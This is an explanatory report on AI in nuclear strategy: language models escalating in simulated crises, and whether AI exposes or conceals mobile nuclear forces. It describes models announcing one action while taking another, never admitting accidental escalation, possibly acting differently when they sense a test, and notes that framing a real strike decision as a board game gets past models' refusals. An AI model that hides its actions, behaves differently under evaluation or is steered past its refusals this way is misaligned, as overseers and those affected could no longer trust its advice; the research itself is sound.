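Johnson also recommends training people to resist complacency, and the West Point results give some reason to think this could help. Software design matters too. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army, calls for systems that expose uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make users verify the AI's output independently. Software could, for example, ask officers for their own assessment before showing its recommendation, as the experiments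 did. But this takes time, and armed forces hope to save time by using AI.

Training and design help less if the problem is an army's procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing instructions could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Officers who did so would be following instructions, not showing automation bias, and replacing them with better-trained officers would not help unless the army also changed the instructions.

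## How do language models behave when they command in simulated crises?

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often escalate when researchers put them in charge of a country in a simulated crisis. Kenneth Payne (2026) found in *AI Arms and Influence* that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. But changes to the rules or the wording can make the same model ruthless in one experiment and restrained in another.

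The simulation results matter because models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, even though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," as Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). If officers approve such advice with little checking, as Johnson fears, they could adopt a model's tendency to escalate.

### How such an experiment works

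The researcher writes a prompt that explains which country the model leads, what has happened so far and which actions are available. The model replies with its reasoning and its choice, a program works out the consequences, and the next turn begins.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated 14 days in a world of eight fictional nations, all played by the same language model. Each day, every nation wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Nations could also message each other. A separate model summarised the consequences for everyone before the next day began.

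Each action has an escalation score, such as −2 for opening peace negotiations and 60 for a nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). One nuclear attack adds as much to the total as 30 peace negotiations subtract, so a few rare actions can largely determine the average score. Models' outputs are also partly random, so Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times.

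Studies differ in who or what plays the other side. Payne set different models against each other. Other researchers script the enemy's moves, or ask the model for a single decision with no live opponent. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had one model control both sides of a simulated war over Taiwan set in 2030. The choice can affect the result, since a scripted enemy cannot respond to an offer of peace.

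### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it had not gone through the training that rewards models for answers people prefer, and companies do not normally release models in that state.

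*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts to find out whether models are more aggressive than the people they might advise. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a simulated confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with each model simulating a whole team.

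GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 roughly matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The more capable models thus resembled the experts less. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the humans, but these results are too mixed to support that description.

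The simulated teams were also poor imitations of real ones. Their members agreed with each other far too easily, whereas a real team may include someone who objects to a bad plan. Describing the members as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions.

Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether users could reduce escalation. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, and the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered the score to 2.76, 57 per cent below the original. No nation took nuclear action with the de-escalation prompt, whereas in the original setup each nation averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about two in every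 three eight-nation games.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The score also did not measure whether nations achieved their goals, so a leader who surrendered on the first day would have scored well. The added instructions were under 50 words long, and a user could just as easily add instructions of similar length that made the model more aggressive.

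### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

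The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions, including threats, also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew when this was an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than for destroying a country. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents caused it by making GPT-5.2's choices more severe.

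Accidents may also explain some of the tactical nuclear use. On Payne's menu, a nuclear threat is one step below a limited nuclear strike, so an accident could turn a threat into a strike.

No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear signals, threats and attacks.

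Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the enemy about the accidents, but no model explained that an escalation had been unintended. This may be more worrying than the headline figure, because a hotline can prevent an accident from becoming a war only if the side at fault admits the accident.

### One game, turn by turn

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, Payne told both models that the enemy was trying to overthrow their government, and that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders and the end of national independence. The game would last at most 20 turns. Payne acknowledged in the prompt that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

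On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that its conventional forces had weakened and its intelligence was only moderately reliable. It added that the existential stakes and time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. On turn 17, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional assault.

On turn 19, Gemini concluded from such gaps between words and actions that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. It explained that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)" and had to improve its position before turn 20. It limited the strikes to military targets in the disputed territory and ruled out attacks on population centres. The accident rule then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear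 war, which annihilated Gemini's state.

Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But the reasons quoted from GPT-5.2 concern the score and the deadline, not a plan to mislead Gemini. GPT-5.2 also used the phrase "victory metric", which sounds more like a player than a head of government and suggests that it was treating the crisis as a game.

### Did the rules reward escalation?

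If the more aggressive side always gains territory, a side that concedes loses territory unless its enemy concedes more. A model that never concedes may simply be playing to win. Deaths did not count towards the result. Payne also reduced the value of the most extreme nuclear threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first use made later threats more effective. The models didn't see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw how much territory they held.

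In the scenario where Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, Payne had told the players in the prompt that the enemy was about to attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini followed that advice on turn 4.

However, the rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although escalation would have gained territory. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war.

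GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had been spread randomly over the 12 games, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of all six falling in games with deadlines, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also included the threats of regime change and surprise attack. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threats.

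Chupilkin (2026) tested deadlines more cleanly in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each game, two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a model was attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, worst, being attacked while passive. The study used four models and ran 320 games, 80 under each version of the rules.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
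|---|---|
| Two players who do not know when the game will end | 65% |
| Two players who know that it will last ten turns | 100% |
| Three players who do not know when it will end | 81.3% |
| Two players who do not know when it will end but can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts the effect of knowing when the game will end. On turn 10, the last turn, there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other player does. Both players can work this out on turn 9, so they have no reason to wait, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The models were following the game's incentives. The messages helped even though nothing forced the players to keep their promises.

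### How much does the wording matter?

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make a single decision. Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, faces a rival, Beta, that has none and cannot retaliate. After nine scripted rounds of escalation, the model must advise Alpha on the final round. The prompt stresses that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

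| Model | Launches when Alpha is losing (English) | Launches when Alpha is winning easily (English) | Launches when Alpha is winning easily (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
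| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

When Alpha was winning easily and would have won without launching, four models still destroyed Beta in every English run. Claude Opus never did. Claude Haiku usually chose not to launch, even when that meant defeat.

Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and no such instruction, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, although that instruction had no military content. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs.

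This may be because the language affects whether the model's reasoning takes the victims into account. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that the moral language may not have caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. The game framing makes the experiment less realistic, but it shows that a user can avoid a refusal by describing a real decision as a game.

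*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation, and the researchers put real countries in the leading role. Eight models answered every version five times, giving 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

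The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear attack most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

GPT-5.2 was one of the eight models, so it chose a nuclear attack less than 2 per cent of the time here. But it launched in nearly every run of Touchent's experiment, and in Payne's it used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with deadlines. The setup matters more than any fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons.

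The models often gave different answers even when the prompt's wording was identical. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so two officers who asked the same question a minute apart could easily receive different advice.

### Would people do better?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the books and articles that models learn from contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials tend to express their doubts in private.

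This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to tell why a model behaves as it does. If they are right, a model could repeat a government's public bluff to an officer as if it were honest advice. They would rather have models write scenarios for human players, suggest how an enemy might respond and help analyse the notes afterwards.

People also escalate in war games. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, the economist Thomas Schelling met the US defence secretary in 1981 to propose a secret game that would test American war plans under stress. The game, Proud Prophet, was played in 1983 and ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people, by the political scientist Paul Bracken's account. However, playing with other people can also bring out moral concerns. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes this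 happening in 1950s games at the RAND Corporation, although RAND's strategists rarely discussed ethics.

Payne's experiment had no human players, so there is no human result to compare with its 95 per cent. History does not provide a fair comparison either, because although no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, Payne points out that this may partly reflect luck.

Human players know that nobody will die in a game, and a model may know this too. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, while Touchent described the crisis as a simulation. Models escalated in both experiments, so being told that a crisis is simulated does not by itself explain the results. But a model could recognise a test whatever it is told, especially when the countries have names like Alpha and Beta. It might then escalate because the deaths are imaginary, or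 show restraint because it expects researchers to judge its answers.

### Which findings recur?

The most consistent finding, in both nuclear and non-nuclear scenarios, is that models differ from each other and respond strongly to how researchers describe a crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested models in a dispute over Greenland. Mistral Large 3 escalated in 5 per cent of rounds normally, but in 21 per cent after a prompt that emphasised coercion. The effect of a deadline appeared in both Payne's and Chupilkin's experiments, which used very different rules.

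Studies do not consistently find near-universal nuclear use, or the same apparent personality in a given model. Claude appeared calculating and hawkish in Payne's games, while newer Claude models were the most restrained in Touchent's. The effect of which country a model advises or plays also varies. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

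All these experiments used models older than the best ones available in December 2026. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Payne used dates from May 2025, a year and a half before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.2 is about a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The Greenland study used the newest models of these experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they were already available in May 2026.

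No one appears to have published a retest with the models of December 2026. More capable models might be better at resolving a crisis peacefully, but also at winning a game that rewards escalation.

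## Will AI expose hidden nuclear forces or help to conceal them?

A nuclear first strike makes military sense only if it destroys nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Missile silos stay in one place, so an attacker already knows where to aim. Submarines and missiles carried on large lorries survive by hiding. Many analysts fear that AI could combine satellite, radar and undersea data to find them all, making a disarming first strike look possible. But Edward Geist thinks AI will help the side hiding its weapons more than the side looking for them.

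### The case that AI will find the weapons

The hope of seeing everything on the battlefield is older than today's AI. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface (Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book).

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that missiles had become much more accurate, so smaller warheads could destroy protected targets, and that better sensors were making mobile nuclear weapons easier to find. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green criticise this argument and write that it assumes satellites pass over the roads mobile weapons use every 24 minutes while drones and other aircraft watch from a distance.

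The interval matters because a launcher can move between passes. Suppose it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. After 24 minutes it could be anywhere within 24 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,800 square kilometres. If more sensors and faster software cut the interval to two minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres. An attacker who planned to bombard the whole area would need far fewer warheads.

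AI could help expose hidden nuclear forces because the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. China parades its missile launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training software to recognize them are easy to find.

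At sea, AI might help find submarines by combining weak clues. Sonar could pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor could detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite could spot a slight wake on the surface. Navies could also place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must use to reach the open ocean, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most recent argument that a disarming first strike could become possible. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers and silos almost simultaneously, before the enemy could fire on warning, and then stop any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has prevented this so far. A country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford a dense network of radar satellites to track mobile launchers.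 Laser satellites could look for submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow the ones they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the surviving missiles.

Pimpale argues that very accurate, low-yield warheads might also keep deaths in the tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against such an attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even conventional precision weapons might be enough to threaten mobile nuclear forces.

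Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles can easily build more than the defender can afford to intercept. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage.

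Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut in costs look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the products the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI did all the research, development and administration for free, costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

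Some of that might happen, because the price of many components includes a lot of design and testing. A device that a satellite uses to measure its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But if AI only halved the price of the interceptor, the interceptor would still cost $5 million, much more than the missile.

### Why more data may not settle the question

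In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist treats tracking launchers as a problem of reasoning under uncertainty. A tracking system must infer the launchers' locations from signs such as a long shape under some trees, a warm engine or a burst of radio traffic, and each sign has several possible explanations.

More data helps only if the system can identify which data are reliable. If the enemy has put a heater inside a decoy, a second heat sensor will confirm the first and both will be wrong. As Lin explains the argument, the system needs a theory of which reports to ignore or discount, and that theory has to come from outside the data, because any further data used to check it could also be unreliable. In a 2023 interview with NPR, Geist said that you can't "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer".

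Geist's second argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a satellite image shows ten identical launchers and the next image shows ten again. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the launchers in the first image with those in the second. A third image raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion. With two images, software can find the best match quickly without trying every combination. With three or more, no known method is quick in every case, and even a perfect answer is useless if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

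Tracking programs therefore use shortcuts, which depend on assumptions about how targets behave. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, write that existing systems work fairly well when there is little noise or clutter but much worse in difficult conditions. Some analysts think the usual methods are unsound and could give the wrong answer even with good data and perfect programming.

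Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to the complexity argument. The theory describes the worst case, but a commander may face only easier ones, and an approximate answer may be good enough. In the example above, software could immediately reject most of the 13 trillion combinations, because a lorry cannot cover 500 kilometres in ten minutes.

However, an enemy can create hard cases on purpose. It could send identical lorries into the same tunnel and have them leave in a different order, so that an observer can no longer use speed and distance to tell them apart. The argument about unreliable data is even stronger, because it would apply even to an infinitely fast computer.

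### Could AI plan a nuclear war?

The same limits would affect an AI that planned a nuclear war. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer called WOPR simulates nuclear war and nearly starts a real one. Geist told NPR that armed forces are not eager to replace human decision-makers with such a machine, though they are very interested in other uses of AI. A real WOPR would have to plan with incomplete and possibly false information about the enemy. Geist and Blumenthal argue that wrong assumptions would lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions.

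Greater intelligence would not guarantee success in nuclear bargaining either. Geist draws on Thomas Schelling, who showed that a side can gain by making itself less rational. A negotiator who throws away his hearing aid can no longer hear the other side's threats, so the other side has a reason to give in. Geist therefore worries more about AI surpassing humans in ruthlessness than in intelligence.

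Geist also writes that some nuclear wars are potentially winnable, but told NPR that winning requires an enemy who lets you win. For example, a president might mistake a real attack for a false alarm and fail to retaliate until it was too late. An attacker could not count on such a mistake, however good its planning software was.

Geist's alternative is an "Anti-WOPR", which would stop the enemy from understanding the battlefield well enough to plan a disarming strike. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* quotes his prediction that states will have to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness".

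### How a fog-of-war machine would work

A fog-of-war machine is an AI system designed to confuse an enemy about what is happening on the battlefield. Geist and Blumenthal describe it as an automated planner of deception. It would probably be a network of software, decoys, transmitters and real vehicles.

To hide mobile launchers, an AI system would first need a model of how the enemy searches for them. The defender can photograph its own launchers from every angle, measure their heat and radar reflections, record their radio traffic, and use this data to train a recognition program that resembles the enemy's. The enemy has to build its program from whatever glimpses the defender allows, so the defender starts with better data.

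The model must also include what the enemy expects. If enemy analysts believe that launchers always leave their base at night with two escort vehicles, a decoy that does the same will be more convincing, and a real launcher that leaves alone at noon may attract less attention.

The planner would then test many combinations of decoys, movements and signals against its model and choose those that most often produced the wrong answer. Convincing fakes could come from a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake examples, another tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. The technique became famous for photographs of people who do not exist, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce fake radar or heat signatures. Insight Turkey also lists faked signals intelligence, false data fed to the enemy in real time and physical objects designed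 to fool image recognition.

Finally, the machine would learn from the enemy's reaction. If a surveillance drone turned towards a decoy, the planner could record what had attracted it and use more of the same. This is probably the hardest step, because the hider cannot see most of what enemy analysts conclude, and an enemy that recognised the decoy might send the drone anyway to conceal that it knew. The hider could get more feedback by simulating attacks on its own forces, but the simulations would rely on its guess about the enemy's software.

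Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) calls the use of AI to mislead an enemy's AI "machine-to-machine deception". It notes that the laws of war generally permit deception, with narrow exceptions.

### False facts and missing possibilities

A hider can mislead an enemy about the facts or about which possibilities exist. Geist calls a contest involving the second kind of deception "ontological confrontation". In computing, an ontology is the set of categories a program uses to describe the world.

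Suppose that an enemy's software sorts vehicles into launchers, decoys and ordinary lorries. A plywood launcher misleads it about where a launcher is, but a better image may correct the error because "decoy" is one of its categories. If the hider instead puts missiles in standard shipping containers carried by lorries, the software has no category for a lorry with a hidden missile. It will label them all as ordinary lorries, and sharper images will only increase its confidence in that label.

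More evidence would not help. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, an explanation's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence. An explanation that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in 2025 seems to have worked in a similar way. Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft, according to *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025). Russian defenders presumably did not expect drones to be launched from ordinary trucks.

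A hider can also create a situation with several reasonable interpretations, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm. Geist calls this "engineered multistability". Geist and Blumenthal illustrate the idea with a computer-generated image that resembles a furnished room but contains no recognisable object. They suggest an army could use decoys, false radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment to make a whole area equally hard to interpret.

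Hiding weapons where an enemy's software isn't designed to look is a powerful but fragile strategy. Once the enemy learned about missiles hidden in shipping containers, it could update its software to look for them and search every container port. All the weapons hidden this way would become vulnerable at once.

### How many launchers would survive?

A very good search can still leave enough weapons to destroy several cities. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If five survived and each fired one warhead that killed 300,000 people, as in the earlier examples, 1.5 million people would die.

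| Launchers | Average survivors if the attacker destroys each with 95% probability | Chance that none survives at 95% | Chance that none survives at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |

If AI raised the success rate against each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent, an attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a force of ten launchers, but would still be more likely than not to miss at least one in a force of 100. AI-assisted counterforce is therefore a more realistic threat to countries with small arsenals, unless they also have submarines or other weapons that are hard to find.

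Even 95 per cent would be difficult to achieve. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. The attacker must find it, track it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. If each of the four steps works 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 81 per cent of the time, and 19 of the 100 launchers survive on average.

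Missile defence would help the attacker. If interceptors had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of five surviving warheads, the chance of stopping all five would be about 33 per cent. But a surviving missile may carry several warheads, as well as decoys that make interception harder.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker's errors are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers use the same disguise, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker can see through it. If it can, it destroys every launcher; otherwise it destroys none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. Other shared weaknesses, such as a broken radio code that reveals every position, would have a similar effect. A country can reduce this danger by using several kinds of disguise and weapon.

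An attacker may also struggle to know which of these situations it is in. Winter-Levy notes that no country can rehearse a disarming strike against another's real submarines. A claim of 95 per cent would have to be based on simulations and exercises, which might share the tracking software's mistaken assumptions.

### How much would decoys help?

Decoys make an attacker's detections less reliable. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 launchers are hidden among 900 decoys. If a sensor flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 30 per cent of the decoys, it flags 95 launchers and 270 decoys, so only 26 per cent of flagged objects are real (95 ÷ 365). If the decoys are so good that the sensor flags them as often as launchers, it flags 855 of them, and only 10 per cent of flagged objects are real, the same share the attacker would expect from picking objects at random.

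The attacker could respond by using several kinds of sensor. The next table shows the results if the sensors are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the attacker fires only at objects that every sensor flags.

| Sensors that must agree | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 270 | 26% | 5 |
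| Two | 90 | 81 | 53% | 10 |
| Three | 86 | 24 | 78% | 14 |

An attacker would waste fewer warheads on decoys if it used three sensors and fired only when they agreed. It would have to fire at 110 objects, instead of 365 with one sensor. But requiring agreement also lets more launchers escape, and an attacker trying to disarm its enemy would need to hit nearly all of them. If it instead fired at anything that at least one sensor flagged, it would have to fire at even more decoys than with a single sensor. AI could help the attacker find a better compromise by weighing the evidence from each sensor.

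It is hard to build a decoy that fools several kinds of sensor. An inflatable launcher may look real in a photograph, but it has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from a heavy lorry. Adding a heater, metal surfaces, realistic tracks and radio signals makes each decoy more expensive. A sensor that exposes decoys also makes the other sensors more useful.

A hider can avoid some of these costs by making real launchers look fake. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic so that the enemy never gets an unaltered example. If such tricks cut the sensor's detection rate for launchers from 95 to 60 per cent, it would flag 60 of the 100 launchers and miss the other 40. It would still flag the same 270 decoys, so only 18 per cent of flagged objects would be real launchers.

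Lalwani points out that some of the best countermeasures are much simpler. A country can stretch netting over roads or move its launchers at night and under heavy cloud. Winter-Levy adds that driving the launchers faster would enlarge the area an attacker must search. A country behind in AI could do all of these things.

### What recent operations show

Recent operations show that deception still works despite satellites, drones and AI. Spiderweb is one example. In another, the United States deceived Iran about when and where its B-2 bombers would strike in June 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). But in both operations the attacker was the one deceiving, and it needed to hide a few vehicles or aircraft only until it struck. A nuclear state would have to hide its launchers through weeks of crisis while a powerful enemy used every available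 sensor to look for them. Successful deceptions also get more attention than those an enemy sees through and keeps quiet about.

Armed forces are also preparing to fool image recognition. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also practise feeding false data to enemy systems and overwhelming them with noise. This training directly addresses the problem of fooling several types of sensor, but it is only evidence of China's intentions and doesn't show how often the tricks work.

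An American team at RAND that includes Geist has drawn similar conclusions. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) compare hiding with finding and advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit deception and large numbers of weapons.

None of this directly tests Geist's theory. In a direct test, one team would hide real launchers and decoys over a large area while another searched for them with the best available AI. The result would be the number of real launchers the searchers found. If any armed force has done this, it has good reason to keep the results secret.

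### Why submarines are harder to find

Submarines need fewer decoys than launchers because the sea already hides them well. Radar cannot penetrate far into seawater. Low-frequency sound is almost the only signal that travels a long way underwater, but temperature, depth and the shape of the sea floor distort it. Growing commercial traffic adds noise, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

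Pimpale's satellites would sight submarines only occasionally, because a submarine does not always leave a detectable wake and a laser satellite needs clear weather. Underwater drones would therefore have to follow each submarine continuously. Horowitz doubts that this is practical, because small drones carry little power and have trouble communicating underwater. A submarine's owner could also mislead the drones by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

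Missing even one submarine could expose an attacker to devastating retaliation. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

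### Could the finder win for a while?

Lin thinks it absurd to assume that nuclear states would do nothing while their weapons became easier to find. When radar exposed bombers, their operators flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped strips of metal to create false echoes. When missile defences appeared, states added more warheads and decoys to their missiles. But countries do not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. Winter-Levy cites historical research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond.

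AI could create another such period if one country made a sudden advance and its rival did not notice. Pimpale's argument is strongest here, because satellites and software might improve faster than a poorer country could build new weapons. The danger would vary by type of weapon. A country could put up netting or deploy simple decoys within months, but a quieter submarine would take years to develop. Until then, its older submarines would depend on noisemakers, patrols closer to home and the attacker's doubt that it had found them all.

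## Would better military deception make nuclear war less likely?

If Geist is right that AI will help hiders more than finders, no country could count on destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, which should make nuclear war less likely. But software that can mislead a rival's targeting officers might also mislead its warning crews and its leaders. Geist and Blumenthal call the result a "deception-dominant world" and expect it to be "more jittery".

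### Geist's tempered optimism

Geist argues that decoys, disguises and fake signals make an attacker's information unreliable. The attacker's leaders know this, so they can't be sure that a first strike would destroy all of the other side's weapons, and they have to expect retaliation. The other side knows that its weapons are safe, so it has no reason to fire them early.

Even mediocre decoys can deter a first strike if they make leaders doubt that it would succeed. Suppose planners tell a president that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every enemy weapon, but the president thinks there is a one in four chance that the enemy has fooled the planners completely. The chance of success is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent, which leaves roughly a one in three chance of losing cities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that even a low probability of a single weapon surviving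 could be enough to deter an attack.

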